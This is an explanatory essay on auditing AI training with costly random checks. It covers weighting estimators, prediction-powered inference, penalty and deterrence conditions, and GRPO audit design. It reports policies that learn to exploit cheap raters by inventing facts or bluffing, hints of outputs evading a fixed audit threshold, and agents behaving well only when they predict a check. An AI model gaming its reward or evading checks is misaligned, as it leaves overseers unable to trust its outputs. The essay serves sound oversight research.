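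The k in the formula is a particular problem for expensive checks because they are often slow. If an expert review takes three months, k includes every decision the policy makes in that time. Doubling either the delay or the damage that one decision can do doubles the bound. Developers can reduce both without more checks, for instance by limiting what the policy may do on its own or by postponing irreversible actions until the results arrive.

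Even when each decision has low stakes, the harms can add up. Christiano considers a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still gradually ruin that world if people could not understand the individual steps. Random checks help here only if the checker can recognise a small harm.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

Besides serving as a warning, the checks can measure how often a policy is right. If every output has the same chance of being checked, the developers can use the share of checked outputs that are right, but this share is misleading if the chances differ.

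In the made-up example of 100,000 answers, 96% of the 90,000 approved answers and 20% of the 10,000 rejected ones are right, or 88.4% overall. Suppose the developers distrust rejections and check 500 answers from each group. They should find about 480 right answers among the approved and 100 among the rejected, or 58% of the answers they checked. Checking more answers in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 58%. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that this kind of bias can persist even with infinitely many audits when the decision to audit depends on something that also predicts the result.

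Inverse-propensity weighting removes the bias by dividing each checked result by its chance of being checked. Approved answers had a 1 in 180 chance, so each one found to be right counts as 180 right answers. Rejected answers had a 1 in 20 chance, so each one found to be right counts as 20. The checks found 480 right answers among the approved and 100 among the rejected, which gives a total of 480 × 180 + 100 × 20 = 88,400, the true number of right answers.

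This works for any known chances of a check, as long as none is zero. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let π be its chance of being checked. The answer adds Y/π to the total if it is checked and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is π × Y/π = Y, so the total is correct on average. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

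Checking at random makes the estimate noisy. Suppose each of the 100,000 answers has a separate 1% chance of being checked, so each right answer found counts as 100. The number of right answers among the checks will average 884, but it will typically be about 30 higher or lower. After weighting, a surplus of 30 makes the estimated total too high by 3,000 right answers, or three percentage points. This typical error from random selection is called the standard error, and here it is about 0.030.

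Much of the noise comes from the varying number of checks. If the developers instead draw exactly 1,000 answers, the standard error is √(0.884 × 0.116/1,000) ≈ 0.0101, or about one percentage point. This estimate still doesn't use the ratings of the 99,000 unchecked answers.

### Correcting the average rating

The ratings are biased, but the checks show by how much. Let F be the cheap score, here 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Over any set of answers,

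average truth = average cheap score + average of (truth − cheap score).

The developers know the first term on the right exactly, because every answer has a rating. They can estimate the second from a random sample of checks. With N answers and n checks, the corrected estimate is

(1/N) Σ F over all answers + (1/n) Σ (Y − F) over the checked answers.

In the example, the average rating is 0.900. Among 1,000 checks, about 36 accepted errors each add −1 to the second sum, about 20 wrongly rejected answers each add +1, and the rest add 0. The correction is (20 − 36)/1,000 = −0.016, so the estimate is 0.900 − 0.016 = 0.884.

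A real sample would not match the expected numbers so neatly. If the developers happened to find 42 accepted errors and 17 wrongly rejected answers, they would estimate 0.875. But the possible error is smaller than before, because only the separating episodes introduce chance into the correction. The variance (the square of the standard error) is

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N.

In the example, the variance is 0.0557/1,000 + 0.09/100,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.0075, compared with 0.0101 for the checks alone. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 86.4%–90.4% to 86.9%–89.9%. The developers could match the original precision with about 550 checks, or 55% as many.

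Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this estimate into a general theory for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. Survey statisticians had long used the version for averages, called the difference estimator. The general theory also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and it requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. Bad predictions make the interval wider but not invalid. However, the model must not have been trained on the measurements used to correct it.

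The correction also works when some outputs are more likely to be checked than others. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) start from each output's cheap score F and, if someone checks the output, add (Y − F)/π, where Y is the result of the check and π is the chance of checking that output. With equal chances, this is the estimate of Angelopoulos and colleagues. With unequal chances, it remains unbiased, and developers can concentrate their checks where the cheap score is likely to be wrong. The best π for an output is proportional to the square root of the cheap score's expected squared error. On data from opinion research, the census and the study of proteins, the method in some cases saved 80% or more of the labels that classical estimation would have needed.

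The gain depends on how much the difficulty varies. In the example, the raters are wrong about 4% of the answers they approve and 20% of those they reject, so rejected answers should be about 2.2 times as likely to be checked. Making about 800 checks on approved answers and 200 on rejected ones lowers the standard error only from 0.0075 to 0.0071. The gain would be much larger if developers could identify a small group of answers that contained most of the errors.

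### Why the saving shrinks during training

Developers can improve the estimate by giving the cheap scores less weight when they are less informative. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way, which is to multiply F by a number λ wherever it appears. Setting λ = 0 removes the cheap scores, and λ = 1 gives the estimate above. The best value in the example is about 0.75, which reduces the required number of checks from 55% to about 50%.

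No unbiased method can do much better with random checks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for right-or-wrong scores the cheap scores can make each check worth at most

1/(1 − r²)

ordinary checks, where r is the correlation between the cheap score and the truth. In the example r² is about 0.51, so the limit is just over two, however many cheap ratings the developers collect. This is a modest benefit from raters who judge 94.4% of the answers correctly.

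Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit is at most two if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. They focus mainly on language models that grade newer and better models, but note that the result applies equally to crowdworkers. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the limit exceeded two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

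Training makes the problem worse because the policy learns to win approval. The table compares the original example with an invented later stage in which raters approve almost everything.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and right | 86,400 | 83,000 |
| Approved but wrong | 3,600 | 15,000 |
| Rejected but right | 2,000 | 400 |
| Rejected and wrong | 8,000 | 1,600 |
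| Approval rate | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Correctness rate | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| Standard error from 1,000 checks alone | 0.0101 | 0.0118 |
| Standard error with the cheap scores (λ = 1) | 0.0075 | 0.0115 |
| Checks needed for the same precision | 55% | 96% |

In the later stage the raters still agree with the truth on 84.6% of answers, but their approval now barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If they approved every answer, F would be 1 throughout and the corrected estimate would equal the plain average of the checks. Dorner and colleagues prove that even a very high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in checks. For instance, if 94% of answers are right, raters who approve 94% of answers at random will agree with the truth about 89% of the time, though their ratings contain no information about which answers are right.

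The estimate stays unbiased as the policy learns to exploit the raters, but the correction grows from 1.6 points to 14.6, so the estimate relies more on the checks and less on the cheap scores. Developers who planned for 550 checks based on the early figures would need about 960 by the later stage, alongside the cheap scores, to match the precision of 1,000 checks alone.

They also can't reuse the early correction. Subtracting 1.6 points from the later approval rate would give an estimate of 96.4% correct, which is 13 points too high. The correction measures one scorer's error on one policy's outputs, so it has to be calculated from recent outputs.

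The same change affects how developers should divide a budget between ratings and checks. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed check rate for measuring an average:

√[(c/C) × M/(V − M)].

Here c is the cost of a cheap score, C the cost of a check, M the mean squared error of the cheap scores, and V the variance of the truth. If a check costs as much as 1,000 ratings, the best checking rate in the early stage is about 3.5%. The budget for 100,000 ratings and 1,000 checks would instead pay for about 30,800 ratings and 1,070 checks. The standard error would fall only to 0.0073, so developers lose little by checking 1%.

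In the later stage, M (0.154) exceeds V (0.138). The formula no longer applies once M comes close to V or exceeds it, and the best policy is then to check every sampled output and ignore the ratings. This method loses the 4% saving that remains in the table because it decides each check by a separate random draw, which lets a large bias in the ratings add noise. Developers don't know M or V in advance, and both can change during training.

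### A ladder of labels

There may be several levels of judgement between a quick rating and the truth. A legal memo could get a quick rating from a layperson, an hour's review by a lawyer, or a week's study by a panel of specialists. Christiano's *Semi-supervised learning from side information*, written in February 2016, a few months before his essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, describes a version of the idea for a series of increasingly expensive labels. The most expensive label remains the target, and the cheaper ones serve as side information about it.

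For averages, the arithmetic is the same correction applied at each rung. Cowen-Breen and colleagues call this arrangement a cascade:

average quick rating + average of (lawyer − quick rating) + average of (panel − lawyer).

Suppose laypeople rate 100,000 memos and approve 90%. A lawyer reviews a random 2,000 of them, disagrees with the lay rating on 5%, and approves 1.3 percentage points fewer. Both a lawyer and the panel review a separate random sample of 200. The panel disagrees with the lawyer on 1% of these and approves 0.3 points fewer. The estimate of the panel's approval rate for all the memos is therefore 90 − 1.3 − 0.3 = 88.4%, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Using the same 200 panel verdicts to correct the lay ratings directly would give a standard error of about 1.7 points.

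The middle rung helps because the lawyers' judgments are close to the panel's, so a small sample of panel reviews is enough to measure the remaining difference. If lawyers made the same mistakes as laypeople, their reviews would add cost and hardly any information. Without the panel, any errors that both the lawyers and the laypeople missed would stay in the estimate. The panel is the top rung and defines what counts as correct, so the lower rungs can't be used to correct its judgments.

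Sometimes another method uses the budget better than a strict cascade. The method of Cowen-Breen and colleagues uses the scores' costs and correlations to determine which combinations of scores to collect, and how often. In experiments on evaluating language models, it used mostly cheap automatic raters when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. If the developers know the correlations, the method is provably the best possible in the worst case. Otherwise they have to estimate the correlations from a pilot sample or older data, and the harm from a wrong estimate depends on how far the new data differ from the data they used. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds the option of choosing a rater separately for each case, and tests it on healthcare monitoring tasks.

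### Using a check to train the policy

A corrected average is useful for deciding whether a training run is going well or which version of a policy to keep. Ao and colleagues prove that cheap scores alone, however many are collected, can't guarantee the right choice between versions of a system, because the bias may differ between versions. In the table, the raters prefer the later policy by eight points, although it is five points less accurate. With 1,000 checks on each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the checks would almost certainly reveal the decline.

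An average like this does not show which answers to reward. Subtracting 1.6 points from every answer's reward would lower right and wrong answers equally, so training would favour the same answers as before. To change what the policy learns, developers can use a check in either of two ways.

One way to correct the ratings is to change the reward of the checked episode. At a check rate of 1%, replacing the rating F with the true result Y hardly lowers the average reward for accepted errors. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by setting the reward to F + (Y − F)/0.01 in checked episodes and leaving it at F in all others. An accepted error then gets 1 in 99% of cases and 1 − 100 = −99 in the other 1%, so its average reward is exactly zero. A correct answer that the raters reject gets 100 when someone checks it and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.

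On average, then, the policy receives the true reward, and developers don't need a theory about which errors resemble each other. But the corrections come from about 56 episodes in 100,000, each with a reward about 100 times the usual size. Developers would need to test whether reinforcement learning can use such rare, large corrections.

The other way to correct the cheap scores is to retrain the scorer. If the scorer is a reward model, the developers can add the 1,000 checked answers to its training data and then rescore all 100,000 answers. The 36 accepted errors may share a trait, such as confident references to cases that don't exist. A reward model that learns to penalize this trait will also lower the scores of many of the 3,564 accepted errors that nobody checked. Each check then affects thousands of episodes, and the rewards keep their normal size.

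This benefit depends on the errors sharing a feature that the scorer can detect. Random selection ensures that each kind of error appears among the checks in proportion to its frequency, but it can't ensure that the scorer generalises correctly from them. For example, a scorer might learn to penalise all references to court cases, including real ones. Weighting makes the reward for each answer correct on average, whereas a retrained scorer may still give any answer the wrong score.

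Developers can measure the new scorer's error by applying the corrected estimate to it, but they need checks it wasn't trained on, because its errors on the training checks will look too small. They could use 700 checks for retraining and keep 300 for measurement. If the retrained scorer disagreed with the truth on 2% of answers instead of 5.6%, those 300 checks would give a standard error of about 0.008, nearly as good as 1,000 checks with the old scorer. Zrnic and Candès mention cross-fitting as a less wasteful alternative. Developers split the checks into several parts, train a scorer on all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

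Even this measurement goes out of date once training resumes, because the policy then adapts to the new scorer.

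## How rare can the checks be?

A policy keeps adapting to whatever scores it, so developers have to keep checking throughout training, and the check rate largely determines the cost. If the rate is too low, the checks may never sample an accepted error, or they may catch some but still leave errors more rewarding than honest answers. A rate high enough to prevent one of these failures may not prevent the other.

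### Finding an error at all

Suppose accepted errors make up a fraction d of a policy's outputs. The chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nd) when d is small. This falls to 5% when nd is about 3, so developers need about 3/d random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one accepted error.

In the made-up example of 100,000 answers, 3.6% are accepted errors, and 83 checks are enough to be 95% sure of finding one. If only one output in 10,000 is an accepted error, 1,000 checks will find one about 10% of the time, and developers need 30,000 checks to be 95% sure. At an assumed $100 a check, that is $3 million. Such a rare error can still matter, since a service that answers ten million questions a day would make it 1,000 times a day. Few experiments test errors this rare. In the GRPO runs of Moya and colleagues and of *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026),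 about a quarter or more of the outputs were accepted errors at the start, so a dozen checks would have been enough.

The figure of 3/d is also a minimum. If a policy makes ten unrelated kinds of error, each in one output in 10,000, developers need about 53,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing every kind. If the checkers recognise only 80% of the errors, developers need a quarter more checks. The number rises as the policy improves, because the remaining errors are rarer.

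At a check rate p, each accepted error escapes with probability 1 − p, so the policy can make about 3/p of them before developers have a 95% chance of having caught one. That is about 300 errors at a check rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%, however common or rare the errors are. An error that training reinforces will become more frequent, so random checks will eventually find it, but by then the policy may have received approval for it hundreds of times.

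### Making errors unprofitable

Once developers find an error they can penalise it, but the penalty has to outweigh what the same error earns when nobody checks. Compare an accepted error with the best honest answer the policy could have given to the same prompt. Let g be the extra reward the error earns when it escapes a check, and let F be how far it falls below the honest answer when a check exposes it. (F now stands for a penalty, and no longer for the cheap score.) The error's average advantage is (1 − p)g − pF, so training favours the honest answer on average only if

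pF > (1 − p)g.

| Check rate p | Penalty F must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | g |
| 10% | 9g |
| 1% | 99g |
| 0.1% | 999g |

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent condition for a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides which answers to inspect. They note that the solver can have an incentive without reasoning about rewards, because training makes whatever earns more reward on average more likely.

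The gain g depends on what else the policy could have done. Suppose raters approve 90% of a policy's correct legal memos and 95% of its most persuasive wrong ones, and approval earns a reward of 1. Then g is 0.05, and at a check rate of 1% a penalty of 5 is enough to offset it. Now suppose the policy doesn't know the law on some point. It can admit this and earn nothing, or bluff and earn nearly 1. Here g is about 20 times as large, and so is the penalty needed to deter bluffing.

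Withdrawing the reward from a caught error may therefore not be enough. For the policy that can write a correct memo, a caught error would earn 0 instead of the 0.9 that a correct memo earns on average, so F is 0.9 and checking about 5.3% of the memos removes the advantage. For the policy that doesn't know the law, a caught bluff would earn 0, the same as an admission of ignorance, so F is zero and bluffing still earns more on average at any check rate below 100%. Developers would have to give caught bluffs a negative reward or give some reward for admitting ignorance.

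### Can a heavy penalty replace frequent checks?

The condition suggests that, if only the product of p and F matters much, developers could save money by running a tenth as many checks and making the penalty about ten times as heavy. Economists have studied this trade-off in law enforcement since *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated an offence as a choice that a person makes when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average. But catching more people requires spending more on police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs the state hardly anything extra.

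*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of this literature, sets out the argument. If fines are below the highest possible level, the state can raise them and lower the probability of detection in proportion, keeping the same deterrence at lower cost. For a fixed probability, the best fine for someone who doesn't mind risk is the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula the survey traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Inverse-propensity weighting likewise divides by the probability of a check, and its reward of −99 for a caught error at a 1% check rate equals the break-even penalty when g is 1.

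This logic leads to absurd results when taken to its limit. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, consider an organisation that buys text from an AI provider and cannot see whether the provider is secretly using a cheaper model. The organisation scores every output cheaply and can pay for a closer inspection. They prove that if it can commit to any inspection rate and promise any payment, there is generally no best contract that relies on costly inspection. The organisation can always halve the inspection rate and double the payment for passing an inspection, which leaves the provider's expected income unchanged and halves the cost of inspections. Repeating this step pushes the inspection rate towards zero and the payment towards infinity.

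Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if the organisation can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, or if inspection can never increase the payment. Real organisations also have limited budgets, and providers dislike contracts that pay a fortune once in a million jobs. These two obstacles don't apply directly to training, where a reward is just a number and the policy has no savings to lose, but heavy penalties cause other problems there.

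One is that checkers make mistakes. Let S = F + g be the full amount that a check takes from a caught error, so that with perfect checks the condition becomes pS > g. If checkers miss a fraction a of the errors and wrongly condemn a fraction b of the honest answers, it becomes

p(1 − a − b)S > g.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence, because missed errors go unpunished and wrongful penalties make honesty less worthwhile. If a and b are both 10%, S has to rise from 100 to 125 at a check rate of 1% and a gain of 1. That increase seems manageable, but if 4% of the approved answers are wrong, as in the made-up example, almost three-quarters of the penalties would fall on correct answers. Every 1,000 checks of approved answers would penalize 36 wrong answers and 96 correct ones. A policy could learn from this to avoid answering, much as Polinsky and Shavell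 warn that mistaken convictions discourage useful activities.

They also describe a drawback of punishing everything as severely as possible. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no further legal reason to spare the victim. Similarly, if a policy receives the same maximum penalty for a wrong date as for an invented drug dose, the penalty gives it no reason to prefer the smaller error. Since one expert review can reveal many kinds of fault, the penalty should generally increase with the harm.

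Some training methods also limit the effect of a heavier penalty. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the average reward of a group of outputs from each output's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven outputs in a group of eight earn the same approval and the eighth receives a penalty, the eighth's rescaled score is about −2.6, whether the penalty was 5 or 5,000. Developers who use this method can't compensate for rarer checks just by increasing F.

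Finally, heavy penalties for errors can reduce the number of checks if the checker also responds to rewards. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor gains reward for each error it catches and loses some for each inspection. If a catch gains ten times what an inspection loses, and false alarms carry no extra penalty, inspecting is worthwhile only while more than a tenth of the answers are wrong. At the point where both sides are indifferent, a tenth of the answers are wrong, and raising the penalty lowers the inspection rate without changing the error rate. The model doesn't generally settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust both sets of rewards during training. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the check rate in advance, provided they don't cut it as soon as the checks stop finding errors.

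### Frequent mild checks and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the trade-off in training by changing the check rate and the fine while keeping their product constant. The policy, a Qwen language model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered ordinary user requests. The approval proxy was a reward model built on the same base model. Without checks, the proxy's scores kept rising during training while the gold reward levelled off, and the policy invented facts more often. When asked about laws, studies, towns and other things that don't exist, it made up details 97% of the time, up from 83% before reinforcement learning.

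The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, so a check in this experiment meant consulting better models and involved no expert or real-world result. Each training run had 600 steps with 512 outputs per step, or 307,200 outputs in all. An unchecked output earned its proxy score, and a checked output earned its gold score. If a checked output's proxy score exceeded its gold score by more than a set tolerance, the researchers also subtracted F times the excess. They set the tolerance so that about a tenth of the outputs from before reinforcement learning exceeded it.

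Wang and colleagues used short trial runs to choose a value for pF, the expected fine for each unit of excess. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 closed only 17% and 20% of the gap in unearned proxy score between training without checks and training on the gold reward alone. A value of 1 closed 44%, so they used it for the main experiment. They tested three pairs of check rate and fine, which were 2% with a fine of 50, 5% with a fine of 20, and 20% with a fine of 5. If deterrence depended only on the expected fine, all three should have worked equally well.

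The checks fed the gold reward into training, so that reward was no longer an independent test. Wang and colleagues instead had two other language models compare the policy's answers to 300 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of prompts on which these judges preferred the trained policy's answer. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. A negative value means the gold reward rose more than the proxy score.

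| Training | Check rate | Fine F | Checks per run | Win rate | Unmatched gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | none | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Checks without fines | 5% | 0 | 15,400 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted checks | 8.2% | 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 | 5% |
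| Gold reward only | 100% | 0 | 307,200 | 0.757 | −26% |

The probability of a check mattered more than the size of the fine. Across the three pairs, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the check rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). At a check rate of 2%, the severe fines evidently changed what the policy did, since the checks halved the unmatched gain, but the judges found its answers hardly better than with no checks.

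The probable reason is noise. For an output one unit above the tolerance, the expected fine is 1 at all three check rates, but its variance is (1 − p)/p, where p is the check rate. The variance is therefore 49 at a check rate of 2%, 19 at 5% and 4 at 20%. At 2%, each training step had only about ten checked outputs. At the start of training, only about one of those would have earned a fine, and that one output could dominate the step. Wang and colleagues measured each output's advantage, meaning its reward compared with the average for other outputs on the same prompt. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at a check rate of 2%, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without checks. Their training method doesn't rescale rewards by their standard deviation, so it didn't reduce these extremes.

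A risk-neutral offender in Becker's theory knows the odds and cares only about the average outcome. A policy in training learns from a limited number of samples, so two schemes with the same average can produce different results. Judges commonly believe that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment, and Becker concluded that, if they are right, offenders must like risk. Noise in the training signal can also make certainty matter more than severity, even if the policy has no preference for risk.

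More frequent checks also bring more of the gold reward into training, which might explain the improvement without any deterrence. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran checks at a rate of 5% without fines, so a checked output just received its gold score. These checks raised the win rate by 0.014 over training without checks, compared with 0.043 when they added the fine. This suggests the fine accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement at that rate. They didn't run the same comparison at 20%, where the extra gold reward could matter more.

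The results don't show a clear minimum rate. Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the checks from 5% to 20% added only 0.005 to the win rate. But the researchers trained only three copies of the policy for each pair, and results varied considerably between copies at 5%. The useful range could also differ for a larger model, a less reliable check or another training method. The 6,100 checks in the 2% runs were too few to improve the answers much, even though that many checks would have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs in one output in about 2,000.

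Targeted checks reached the highest win rate of any partial scheme. Wang and colleagues scored outputs with the proxy and a second reward model from another family, and checked an output whenever the proxy's score was higher by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of outputs, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the actual rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand checks, targeted checks raised the win rate by 0.0026 and random checks at 5% raised it by 0.0028. The targeted scheme's overall lead of 0.023 over random checks at 5% could also be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.053.

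If the threshold is fixed, the policy can also learn to keep its outputs just below it. Tax economists look for an unusual number of declared incomes just below the level at which a higher rate or closer scrutiny begins. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement scores. They found 3.7% more outputs just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict under targeted checks, and 0.1% more under random checks. The difference of 3.6 points has a confidence interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it is only a weak sign of evasion. The share of outputs above the threshold increased during training, so most outputs weren't moving below it.

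### Does the policy learn a new goal?

Even a well-chosen penalty might teach the policy only to avoid errors like those the checkers caught. Developers hope that a few episodes that separate approval from correctness will make it pursue correctness on every kind of question. The best-known evidence comes from the video game in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in a game called CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels and always rewarded them for getting the coin. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it in test levels where it was also placed at random. Moving it in more of the training levels helped further. An agent that ignores the coin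 will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers compared the results with how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. This comparison is important because, in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had never seen the coin moved still collected it in 59.13% of the test levels.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that what an agent learned could extend well beyond its training examples. They placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. This looks like a change of goal, because training never required the agent to stop for a coin near the start.

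Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment, where they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always somewhere in a region at the top right. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese outside it, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So what an agent learns from the same kind of variation can generalize more broadly in some games than in others.

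Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues filled this gap in 2025 with three maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept pursuing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Much longer training helped only slightly in the third game. The researchers also moved the cheese around one maze to see where trained mice could find it. As the share of separating levels rose, mice found it in more positions. In that maze, the right behaviour seems to have spread gradually from one position to others, with no sudden switch between goals.

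They also prove that a small share of separating levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level. If the share of separating levels is no more than ε, this policy's average reward is also within ε of the best possible. Training may therefore stop at this policy, as it did in the experiments.

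The share of episodes that separate approval from correctness is the check rate multiplied by the rate at which the two disagree. In the made-up example, raters misjudge 5.6% of answers, so a 1% check rate separates the two in only 0.056% of episodes. To reach 1%, developers would have to check about 18% of answers. They couldn't reach 10% even by checking every answer. Heavier penalties can compensate on average, but they add no new examples and introduce the noise that Wang and colleagues observed.

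The games also reward the true goal in every level, whereas a cheap rater rewards any error it accepts. With a 1% check rate, raters reward about 99 such errors for each one that a check exposes. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a safe check rate, or even a safe share of separating episodes, unless the penalties also meet the deterrence condition.

Developers can make more use of the separating episodes they find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that look for levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result and train on those levels more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods taught the right goal when 1% of the levels were separating. The most advanced method also created new levels by making small changes to difficult ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for each level, it worked in all three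 games even when only 0.001% of the levels were separating. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. If there are no separating levels at all, a method has none to train on more often unless its changes happen to create one.

Passing these tests doesn't fully identify the goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues let an agent that had learned to run right pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the part of the network that predicts future reward gave the highest value to stopping there. Training had not distinguished "run right" from "go to the wall", and the part that chooses actions had learned a different rule from the part that predicts reward. A policy that can predict checks can also learn to behave well only when it predicts one,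 which is why *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends including random audits.

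## Which outputs should be checked, and what should a failed check do?

The deterrence condition assigns each accepted error a gain if it goes undetected and a loss if a check catches it. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, both amounts depend on the other answers the policy gave to the same prompt. Approval therefore reinforces some errors strongly and others not at all, so it matters which ones developers check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Shurun Li and colleagues worked out the consequences for GRPO and tested their conclusions in dozens of training runs.

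### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO scores each output against its siblings, the policy's other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a policy writes eight memos on one legal question, and a rater gives 1 to each memo she approves and 0 to the rest. The advantage of an approved memo depends on how many others she approves. (The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven for a group of eight, as Li and colleagues do.)

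| Approved memos out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of each approved memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.47 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.94 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are the same whether the approved memos are right or wrong. A persuasive but wrong memo gets the strongest push the method can give when the question is hard and the other seven memos visibly fail. It gets a seventh of that push if the rater approves six of the other seven, and none if she approves all of them.

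### What should a caught error earn?

Now suppose the rater approves four of the eight memos and all four are wrong. Without checks, each approved memo has an advantage of +0.94. If the developers check all four and give them 0, like any other failure, all eight memos have the same reward and every advantage is zero. The checks stop this group from reinforcing the errors, but they don't push the policy away from them. Approval still reinforces similar errors in unchecked groups.

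Let a be the reward for approval and b the ordinary reward for failure. Li and colleagues propose a "reflected penalty", which gives a caught error a reward of 2b − a, as far below b as a is above it. In the example, this reward is −1.

| Reward for each caught error | Group average | Advantage of the errors | Advantage of the rejected memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
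| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0 (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (2b − a) | −0.5 | −0.94 | +0.94 |

Halving the reward makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the smaller gap back to its original size. For the same reason, a penalty of −100 would push no harder than one of −1. In versions of GRPO that skip this division, the size of the penalty matters, and 2b − a is the only fixed reward that exactly reverses the push.

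The zero in the third row comes from the bluffing problem, in which a caught bluff earns no less than an admission of ignorance. The problem goes away if the policy sometimes finds the right answer. If one of the four approved memos were correct, giving the three caught errors a reward of 0 would change their advantage from +0.94 to −0.35. The ordinary failure reward is therefore weakest on questions the policy never gets right.

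The reflected penalty has the side effect of making the rejected memos more likely, as the last column shows. This is welcome if the policy admits ignorance in those memos, but if they are merely sloppy, training will favour them until the policy finds something better.

### Why check the groups with the fewest passes first?

An output passes if the cheap test accepts it. When all the passing outputs in a group are wrong, checking every one and applying the reflected penalty changes each one's advantage from +A to −A, a reduction of 2A per check. In a group of eight outputs, that reduction is 4.95 when one passes, 1.87 when four pass and 0.71 when seven pass. Developers with a limited budget should therefore start with groups where few outputs pass.

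The method of Li and colleagues works as follows:

1. The cheap test scores every output in the batch, and the developers count the passes in each group.
2. They sort the groups from fewest passes to most, leaving out groups with none and breaking ties at random.
3. They check every pass in the first group, then every pass in the next, until they have checked a set fraction of all the passes in the batch.
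4. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, they check all of it with whatever probability keeps average spending on target.

The sorting uses only the cheap scores, so it adds no cost. The budget is a share of the outputs that pass, so spending also falls if the policy stops producing errors that pass.

Checking whole groups avoids raising the advantages of wrong outputs left unchecked. If the developers check only one of the four wrong memos and give it −1, its advantage drops to −1.77, but the lower average raises the other three from +0.94 to +1.06. In experiments with random selection, however, whole groups did slightly better than single outputs when the penalty was mild and much worse when it was very heavy. The researchers didn't test single outputs chosen from groups with few passes.

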